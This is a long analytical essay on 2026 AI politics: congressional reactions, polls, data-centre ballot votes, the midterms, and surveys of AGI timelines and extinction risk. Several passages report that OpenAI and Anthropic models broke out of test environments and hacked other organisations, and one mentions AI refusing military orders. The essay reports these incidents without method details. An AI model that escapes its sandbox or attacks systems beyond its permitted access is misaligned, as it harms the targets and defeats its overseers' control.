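On 16 April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked there whether people in the AI race "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by the office of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, describes the exchange. Min feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would set sensible limits and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire".

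Members had many other worries, including pornographic deepfakes, energy use and AI that might refuse a military order. Eric Burlison, one of the 21 members a blogger had listed as taking AGI seriously, compared a panellist's factory technology to Star Trek and asked how districts could attract AI firms. Robert Atkinson, founder of ITIF, told members he didn't think AI would kill them, but he wanted the government to fund safety research.

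Anthropic had prompted some of this anxiety by recently announcing a model called Mythos and limiting it to selected customers because it seemed able to break into major institutions. Still, the roundtable shows that some legislators in both parties were already thinking about catastrophe. They voiced their fears at a low-profile meeting while most of Congress was busy with a war and government surveillance. By September dozens of members were saying similar things and demanding action.

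| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face |
| Late July | John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, says he has been working on AI legislation "for quite a while" |
| By 10 August | Anthropic discloses three incidents in which its models left a test environment and hacked someone else |
| 10 August | Nineteen House Democrats ask Speaker Johnson for hearings with AI executives |
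| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quits the industry and warns that AI could kill everyone |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules; Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asks for a special session of Congress |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei urges AI companies to slow down; Altman and Elon Musk agree within hours |
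| 13 September | Johnson warns Congress against emergency regulation |
| 14 September | Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demands a classified briefing for all senators |

The disclosures led to some action before Coxon spoke. Senator Cantwell raised OpenAI's incident at a hearing a week later. In an August letter that no Republican signed, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wanted executives to answer questions under oath. They complained that Anthropic had taken months to detect its models' attacks, and suggested the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine". They also warned about unemployment, an older concern.

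Coxon drew a much bigger response. He wrote on X that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, and included lawmakers who rarely take a forceful position on AI.

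If legislators responded mainly to technical evidence, their biggest reaction would probably have come in July, when OpenAI's disclosure showed that models could escape a test and attack a company. Coxon mostly reported what he and his colleagues believed. Such beliefs are also evidence, especially when someone has given up money to share them. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, and other colleagues publicly agreed with him. Legislators can also understand a researcher's resignation without being able to judge how a model escaped from a test.

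The earlier incidents and the July letter from AI company employees probably made Coxon easier to believe. Timing may also have helped, since Congress was about to return from its summer break and the midterm elections were eight weeks away. A single episode that fits all these explanations can't show which mattered most. After 12 September, with Amodei, Altman and Musk all calling for a slowdown, it is also impossible to separate the effect of Coxon's warning from that of the industry's leaders.

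Some of what looked like a response to Coxon's post had started before it. Solender lists the Sanders–Casar bill among the ideas that members floated after the post, but its sponsors had announced it five days earlier. Sobel presented his bill in London on the day of the post, too soon to be reacting to it. Ted Cruz did change what he said publicly. In March he had named jobs and children's use of AI as his concerns, and now he spoke on television about legislation on "catastrophic risks". But he was working on the bill with Thune, who had been preparing legislation since at least July. The post gave these politicians an audience for proposals they already had.

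Members also drew conclusions that fit their earlier positions. Sanders wanted a ban, and Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring developers to build in a kill switch. Nathaniel Moran, who had told the June 2025 hearing that America had to win the race, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for careful policymaking. Johnson again cited the race with China. According to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, so the pressure may have affected him more than his post suggested.

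Some Democrats were unconvinced too. One, the party's senior member on a House committee, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member still supported a proposal for a special committee on AI, saying it would be "a waste" to have staff learn the subject in depth when the new committee could "do that work for me".

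## What the public thinks and how officials consult it

In early summer 2026, 27% of registered American voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported these results from a poll of 3,008 voters. Legislators can quote the first figure to support a ban on superintelligence, or the second to justify focusing on other issues. Supporters of every position on AI can find a poll that seems to show the public agrees with them, partly because pollsters ask about such different things.

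### Belief and priority

Exactly a quarter of voters in the same poll thought extinction likely without ranking AI as a top issue. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not say it is likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% (2 of 27) of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% (4 of 73) of other voters. Rounding could explain the whole difference, so expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on how voters ranked AI. Most who ranked it highly presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

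Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think voters treat a danger as theoretical until they see it in their own lives. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls showed that voters opposed ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but didn't show how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. Alternatively, many of the 27% may never have held a firm belief, since telling a pollster that something is likely has no consequences for the person answering. Either way, a legislator who warned of extinction that summer could expect a sizeable minority to agree but very few people to base their vote on it.

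### What people expect in other countries

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index compiles several international surveys, including one that Ipsos conducted in spring 2025 with 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Across those countries, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% said such products made them nervous.

About two-thirds of people in the United States and Canada expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico and India expected it to create more than it destroyed. Yet speakers in the US and Canadian lower houses mostly told Chueri and Törnberg's story of opportunity. This contrast suggests that legislators don't simply repeat public fears, though the comparison is rough because a politician can promise new industries and still expect heavy losses elsewhere.

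People worry less about their own jobs. Only 11% of people Ipsos surveyed thought AI was very likely to replace their job within five years, and 56% thought it was unlikely. That may help explain why so few voters make AI a priority, even where most expect it to put people out of work.

Americans are more likely to fear too little regulation of AI than too much. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, 41% thought federal rules on AI would not go far enough and 27% thought they would go too far, though more than a third were unsure. Yet only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country Ipsos surveyed, compared with 39% in Britain and 81% in Singapore. The Pew Research Center asked instead whether the government would regulate AI effectively, and 44% of Americans trusted it to do so. Sanders and Casar want a new federal department for AI,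 though many Americans doubt that the government would regulate AI well.

Pew also asked people in 25 countries which outside powers they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Some American legislators want their country to set the rules for the world, but people abroad trust it less than the European Union, though more than China.

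Those who want governments to concentrate on present uses can cite the Ipsos survey, in which 79% of people thought companies should have to disclose when a product uses AI. Supporters of faster adoption can cite a 2026 survey for Google, in which 58% preferred advancing science and medicine through AI to protecting industries through regulation. But that question presented regulation only as a way to protect existing industries, so people who wanted rules because they feared losing control of AI had no answer to choose.

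### Does Congress follow the public?

Polls don't show whether politicians respond to public opinion. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) looked for a response in the timing of Twitter messages. Schiff collected 4.9 million messages that used the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keywords to identify which were about innovation and the economy, competition between countries, or ethical and social questions such as bias and inequality. A message could fit several of these categories or none.

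If Congress follows the public, members should talk more about AI during or soon after weeks when the public does. Schiff first compared the two within the same week:

| Subject | Public messages | Messages from Congress | Rise in Congress's weekly messages when the public's rise by one standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 925,642 | 417 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
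| Ethics | 242,804 | 413 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 189,640 | 187 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

A standard deviation measures how much the weekly total normally varies. The 22.4% in the first row is about one and a half extra messages a week from all of Congress.

Schiff notes that the effect in the other direction was much smaller. When members of Congress sent more messages, the public total rose by only 2.4%. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems that the public leads Congress, because a same-week correlation doesn't show which group moved first. Congress's total of six or seven messages also varies more, relative to its size, than the public's total of 31,000, so any effect on Congress looks bigger as a percentage. The p-values for the two directions are almost identical, at 0.003 and 0.002.

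Schiff's second test uses the order of events. It treats the number of messages from Congress in week t as depending on the two previous weeks:

C(t) = baseline + a₁C(t−1) + a₂C(t−2) + b₁P(t−1) + b₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

C, P and N are the weekly totals for Congress, the public and the New York Times. The two C terms on the right account for members who were already talking about AI and would have continued anyway. If earlier public messages still help to predict Congress's totals, the public leads, but only in the sense that its messages come first. Schiff fitted similar equations for the public and the newspaper.

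The public led Congress in this sense, not the other way around, and accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in how often members mentioned AI. The same pattern appeared for innovation, but not for ethics or competition. So the many academics and campaigners who press officials to listen to the public's ethical concerns could not count on members of Congress to respond to those concerns.

This kind of test cannot prove that the public influenced members of Congress. Suppose a company announces a new AI system. Enthusiasts discuss it at once, and members mention it a week later, after reading about it in the news. The public's messages would predict the members' messages even if no member had read them. Schiff gives a similar warning about outside events and adds that the models leave out elections. People who put #AI in their messages are also unrepresentative of the public, and are probably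 keener on the technology than most voters.

The result for ethics is less certain than the others. The effect was 13.1% with a p-value of 0.149, so Schiff could not rule out chance, but the public may still have had an influence. The gap between 13.1% and 20.2% could also be due to chance. Between 2017 and 2019, ethics grew from almost none of what Congress wrote about AI to about half, while its share of public messages rose only from 5–6% to 8%. That is a better reason than the p-value to think that members' interest in ethics came from elsewhere. Experts are the most likely source, since Schiff's earlier study found that they mostly drove the debate in those years.

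The data end almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and Schiff did not treat extinction or loss of control as a separate subject. Legislators may respond differently now that far more of their voters have used AI.

### Asking people directly

Officials can also ask the public what it wants. Anyone can reply to a call for comments, such as the one the White House held in 2025 before writing its AI Action Plan. The replies tend to come from people with strong views and organisations with money at stake, so counting them is a poor way to measure public opinion, though a single well-argued reply may be useful. The organisers of a citizens' panel usually pick members by lot, give them evidence and ask them to agree on recommendations. A good panel can show what people would think after studying the subject, which few poll respondents have done. But the organisers choose the evidence and the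 question, and the government doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

Schiff reviews research on why officials might consult people without meaning to listen. Officials can invite only those who already agree with them, misrepresent what people said, or hold a consultation to put off something more demanding. Critics call this "participation-washing". One way to spot it is to check whether officials ever changed a plan because of what they heard.

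American towns gave people more power than that in November 2026, when they held dozens of votes on data centres. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, counted 40 wins out of 41. Ten of the votes on Lundry's list were advisory. In those, officials in effect asked people whether they wanted data centres at all, and an average of 81% voted for the restrictive side.

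Others overturned decisions that officials had made. In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% rejected the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before. In Ashville, Ohio, a similar majority overturned the village's agreement for two data centres and a gas plant.

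Ballot wording mattered, as it does in polls. The restrictive side averaged 76% where the ballot included the words "data center" and 64% where it did not. Only Harwood, North Dakota, voted against the restrictive side. About 75% of 430 voters there rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

About 260,000 people voted on these measures, in places where someone felt strongly enough to get one onto the ballot, so the results probably exaggerate how angry the country is. But they correctly show which side most people are on, because CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported big national majorities against having a data centre built nearby.

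People's reasons for voting against data centres are less clear. Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal heard focus groups call them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Others worried about electricity bills, water and surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and noticed little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. The votes are good evidence of support for halting data centres, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose, but poor evidence that voters share Sanders's fear of superintelligence.

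### What candidates said in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, eight weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. Extinction played a small part in the campaign. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions one advertisement in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned about it. Candidates talked much more about data centres and the companies behind them. The Democrats' campaign committee suggested messages about AI or data centres in almost half of the key House races, often attacking Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

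Republicans used the issue too. A political group backed by President Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported.

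The AI industry's allies often avoided mentioning AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China". A branch of Leading the Future, a network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent about $372,000 on the advertisement. Competition with China apparently appealed to Republican voters more than AI did.

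### Did AI change how people voted?

Analysts disagreed about how much AI mattered to the public, largely because their polls used different questions. Hashim and colleagues reported two October polls in which hardly anyone chose AI as the top issue, and Mills reported a similar result from a Cygnal poll taken after the election. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) cited an NBC exit poll that seems to contradict all three.

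| Poll | Question | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue, in the voter's own words | Under 0.5%, including data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

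The first three questions allow only one answer, and most voters choose the economy or something else that affects their daily lives. In the exit poll, a voter could call AI, prices and health care all major factors. The poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so the 56% includes people who were worried only about their electricity bills. CBS also reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but American networks have usually shared one exit poll, so this may be the same result.

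Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relied on the exit poll for its headline. Lundry said the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part voters could see. Lundry's reading fits more of the evidence. According to CBS News, most Republican voters also opposed a data centre in their area, but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. If AI had decided many votes, more of them should have switched.

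Campaign spending on AI doesn't settle the question either. AI-focused political groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In the South Carolina race, Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". By Gage's count, all 11 targets of two groups hostile to AI companies lost, though the list includes one senator twice. Nearly all the targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effects of the money from those of the Democratic wave.

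Public First, a network that wants stronger AI safeguards and has received money from Anthropic, supported candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat a Republican supported by Public First. Judging by these results, voters did not care more about AI safety than about party.

The most expensive contest over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but no well-known candidate in the race opposed AI regulation. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the safety law and supported a halt to building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out.

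Many voters still wanted the winners to act. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in Newsweek's webinar that people "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing", but felt that the world was moving beyond their control. Young union members in Michigan asked him what AI would do to the careers they were just starting, and he admitted that policymakers did not yet have a good answer.

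Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided votes outside some local contests, but that the election result made strong AI legislation much more likely. Democrats will need fewer Republican votes, and members of both parties have less reason to fear the industry's money after its defeats. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved in the first few months of 2027, although President Trump could still refuse to sign it.

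## How officials' expectations compare with expert forecasts

Between 29 January and 3 February 2026, three members of the House of Lords gave different accounts of when experts expect AI to surpass people. Lord Clement-Jones said many experts predicted superintelligence "within five to 10 years", as quoted by the blogger lovkush in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*. Lord Leong gave 2030, and Lord Ranger gave 2040 to 2045.

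Each of these officials could have found experts who agreed with them. A legislator who expects superintelligence in five years and sees a real chance of disaster has good reason to support a bill like Sobel's, while one who expects it in the 2060s can focus on present uses of AI and wait for better evidence.

### What officials expect

The most detailed evidence about American national security officials comes from *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 practitioners and experts that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The median respondent's best guess was that AGI would arrive in 2032, with 90% confidence that it would arrive by 2040. Of those surveyed, 33% expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10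 million people or more by 2050.

Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department, a third in the president's executive office, and 17% in or for Congress. Some were former officials or outside academics. IST sought out people with relevant experience, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who have never had to think about AI might answer quite differently. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the survey and was a partner in it. Readers therefore have reason to look closely at the questions, though the institute's involvement doesn't show that anyone slanted them.

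Only 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2050 at 5% or more. Unless many people skipped the question, the typical respondent thought AGI was about six years away but gave such a catastrophe less than a 5% chance.

Speakers at IST's launch event made the survey results sound worse than they were. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) quotes their remarks. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who directs IST's work on AI security policy, said respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years", but two-thirds of them had not said they expected this. Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins University said that 70% thought AI already made biological weapons meaningfully easier to develop, but only 33% thought so, and another 37% expected it within two or three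 years.

Tkeshelashvili also pointed out that the survey closed just before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Respondents might be more worried now. Even before the attack, no one who answered a question about a rogue AI in a computer network was highly confident that its operators could regain control. Almost half said that would depend entirely on how the system had been set up.

Local officials are less involved with AI and seem more pessimistic about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT came out.

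| Expected overall effect of AI up to 2100 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or very positive | 37% | 22% |
| Negative or very negative | 35% | 55% |

Each survey had about 500 respondents, so chance alone would rarely move a result by more than six points. The 20-point rise in negative answers therefore reflects a real change in opinion, unless different kinds of officials answered the second survey. Hatz and colleagues can't show that ChatGPT caused the rise. Of the respondents, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community between 2025 and 2050, and 17% expected it to add some. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar effects but disagreed about policy, much as state legislators did in 2021.

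Hatz and colleagues asked whether AI would be good or bad but not when AGI would arrive, so their results can't confirm or contradict IST's date of 2032. About half of the local officials said they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI.

### What forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, then the largest survey of its kind. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible by giving three pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

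The 2047 estimate is 13 years earlier than the 2060 estimate that the same method had given a year before. Between 2016 and 2022, the estimate had moved by only one year. The 2047 estimate is now three years old and reflects what researchers thought shortly after ChatGPT appeared.

People who work on the dangers of AI expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk estimated the year by which there would be an even chance of AGI. The median answer was 2033, and about three-quarters answered 2035 or earlier. The organisers acknowledged that people who choose this work have usually already concluded that the risks deserve attention. People who expect AGI much later also have less reason to enter the field.

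The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel designed to include more kinds of forecaster. Over three years, the institute is repeatedly questioning AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier tournaments on geopolitical events. In the first rounds, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes later rounds in which the institute asked when AGI would arrive. The institute also asked panellists how long a task AI systems would soon be able to complete, a forecast that can be checked within a year or two.

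Some of the newest forecasts give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. He gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, but saw about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029.

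| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Even chance or best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 111 national security practitioners, April–July 2026 | AGI, which IST's headline findings leave undefined | 2032 |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| 1,714 AI researchers, October 2023 | Unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
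| 774 AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The third and fourth rows come from the same survey. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to a question about tasks or one about occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people asked about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them notice how much some jobs involve.

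If a change of wording can move a date by 69 years, the close match between IST's 2032 and the safety leaders' 2033 is weak evidence that the two groups agree, since they may have been predicting different things. Several of the safety leaders said that including physical jobs had made their dates later, and one put the difference at one to three years.

The safety leaders' definition is closest to the one in the fourth row, since both cover jobs that machines could do, whether or not machines are doing them yet. But the safety leaders said 2033, and the group in the fourth row said 2116. The safety leaders' definition requires only 90% of jobs, they answered more than two years later, and they were already worried about AI. It is unclear how much of the 83-year gap each of these differences explains.

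Comparing answers to the same question at different times works best. Researchers' forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, and local officials became more negative about AI between 2022 and 2023. Both groups' views changed most in the year after ChatGPT's release.

### How dangerous they think it is

Estimates of danger are even harder to compare, because they differ in outcome and deadline as well as in who made them. The first two rows below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), an earlier round of the researcher survey.

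| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | An "extremely bad" effect on humanity, such as extinction | None | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment because people can't control AI | None | Median 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI causes at least 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% gave at least 5% |

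The practitioners apparently put the chance of ten million deaths by 2050 at less than 5%. One would expect people to think this more likely than extinction, a far larger disaster, so the low estimate suggests that the practitioners are less worried than the researchers were, though it leaves out anything that happens after 2050. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. That is about 80 times IST's threshold, so a low probability from the panel and a higher one from IST could both be right.

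AI researchers are more hopeful than their extinction estimates suggest. In 2023, 68% of them thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, while only 22% of local officials expected AI's overall effect to be positive. This may be partly because the officials were thinking about surveillance and misinformation, which 83% and 69% of them expected to increase, whereas researchers know more about what AI might do for science. Nearly half of the hopeful researchers still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

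### Wording, samples and track records

Even how a question is framed affects the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. Both versions should produce the same probability curve, but the first group's answers implied an even chance within 34 years and the second group's within 17. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. A campaigner who wanted an early date and an opponent of regulation could each quote the half of the sample that suited them.

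Forecasters can also misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched what had happened. It then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. These quantities differ, because someone who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed this out.

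*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that much of the disagreement about AGI comes from different definitions. But it also finds that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Agreeing on a definition would therefore help officials compare forecasts, but they would still have to decide which forecasters to believe.

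The review itself makes a mistake about definitions. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour, the 2116 milestone, requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain why it comes so late. However, Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the draft and that people checked it. Whoever made the error, an official who relied on the review would wrongly think the 69-year gap had been explained.

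People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2023, and half of those who did put the risk of something like extinction at 5% or more. That is only about one in 13 of everyone contacted, and any broader conclusion depends on whether the other 85% hold similar views.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue that the survey's design undermines its value. They object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

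That 3% is more consistent with the earlier survey than it seems. A researcher could see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Many American voters likewise thought extinction likely without making AI a priority. Another 4% of the researchers named alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. Their open question is better for learning what researchers are thinking about, and the older survey for learning whether they rule out catastrophe.

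O'Donovan and colleagues also had more trouble getting answers. They emailed 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 replies, a little over 4%. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ*, a defence of the older survey, that it paid respondents and described the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people who fear extinction would have no special reason to reply. It also found that the median estimate was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from worried people replying in disproportionate numbers.

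The survey is weaker evidence that 5% is a precise estimate. Someone who has hardly thought about a question and isn't used to probabilities may write 5% to mean "unlikely but possible". Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that respondents had to judge a hypothetical AI without knowing what it could do or when it would exist. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth knowing whether AI researchers considered the risk real.

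*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach if a system keeps running. Reading about these ideas may make people worried, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

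Forecasters of AGI have no track record because nobody can score a forecast of an event that hasn't happened. Unlike weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether they were right, they can't use results to adjust. Sarma and colleagues list this among the field's main weaknesses, and the jobs estimate by Sanders's staff has the same problem. Shorter-term forecasts can be scored, as in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, but skill at predicting next year's models may not carry over to predicting 2040.

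AI has now reached one of the milestones in the 2023 survey. Researchers thought it would take more than ten years for AI to have an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, which some 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. One early solution doesn't prove that the researchers were badly wrong, since even odds in the 2030s or later leave some chance of earlier success, but it is a reason to suspect that their 2047 forecast is also too late.

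### The survey figure in the Lords debate

In the 29 January debate on pausing superintelligence, Lord Strasburger cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers. According to Parallel Parliament, he said a majority had given at least a 10% chance that superintelligence "could cause an outcome as bad as human extinction".

The survey exists, and the figure is nearly right. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied. The survey asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On that question, 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, just short of a majority.

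Lord Strasburger may have been thinking of a different question. AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. The median was 10%, so at least half of that group did answer 10% or more. But a different group estimated the chance of the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median was only 5%. If both groups are typical, these answers are inconsistent, because failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome.

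*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) suggests that the medians of 5% and 10% may differ because many people gave one of those two answers and the median fell close to the boundary between them. If 49% of one group and 51% of another say 10% or more, the medians can be 5% and 10% although the groups hardly differ. AI Impacts adds that a specific story about losing control may also feel more likely than a vague one. In either case, a legislator who quotes the 10% figure should know that a slightly different question gave a median of 5%.

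His wording is closest to the 2023 survey. According to Grace and colleagues' summary, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to "outcomes as bad as human extinction". Someone preparing the speech may have taken the phrase and the majority from the 2023 survey and the date from the 2022 one. If so, he used only the top of the range.

He also referred to superintelligence, which he had defined as far superior to the best human brains, when the forecast was about machines that outperform human workers. The researchers distinguished between the two. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years of machines outperforming human workers, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

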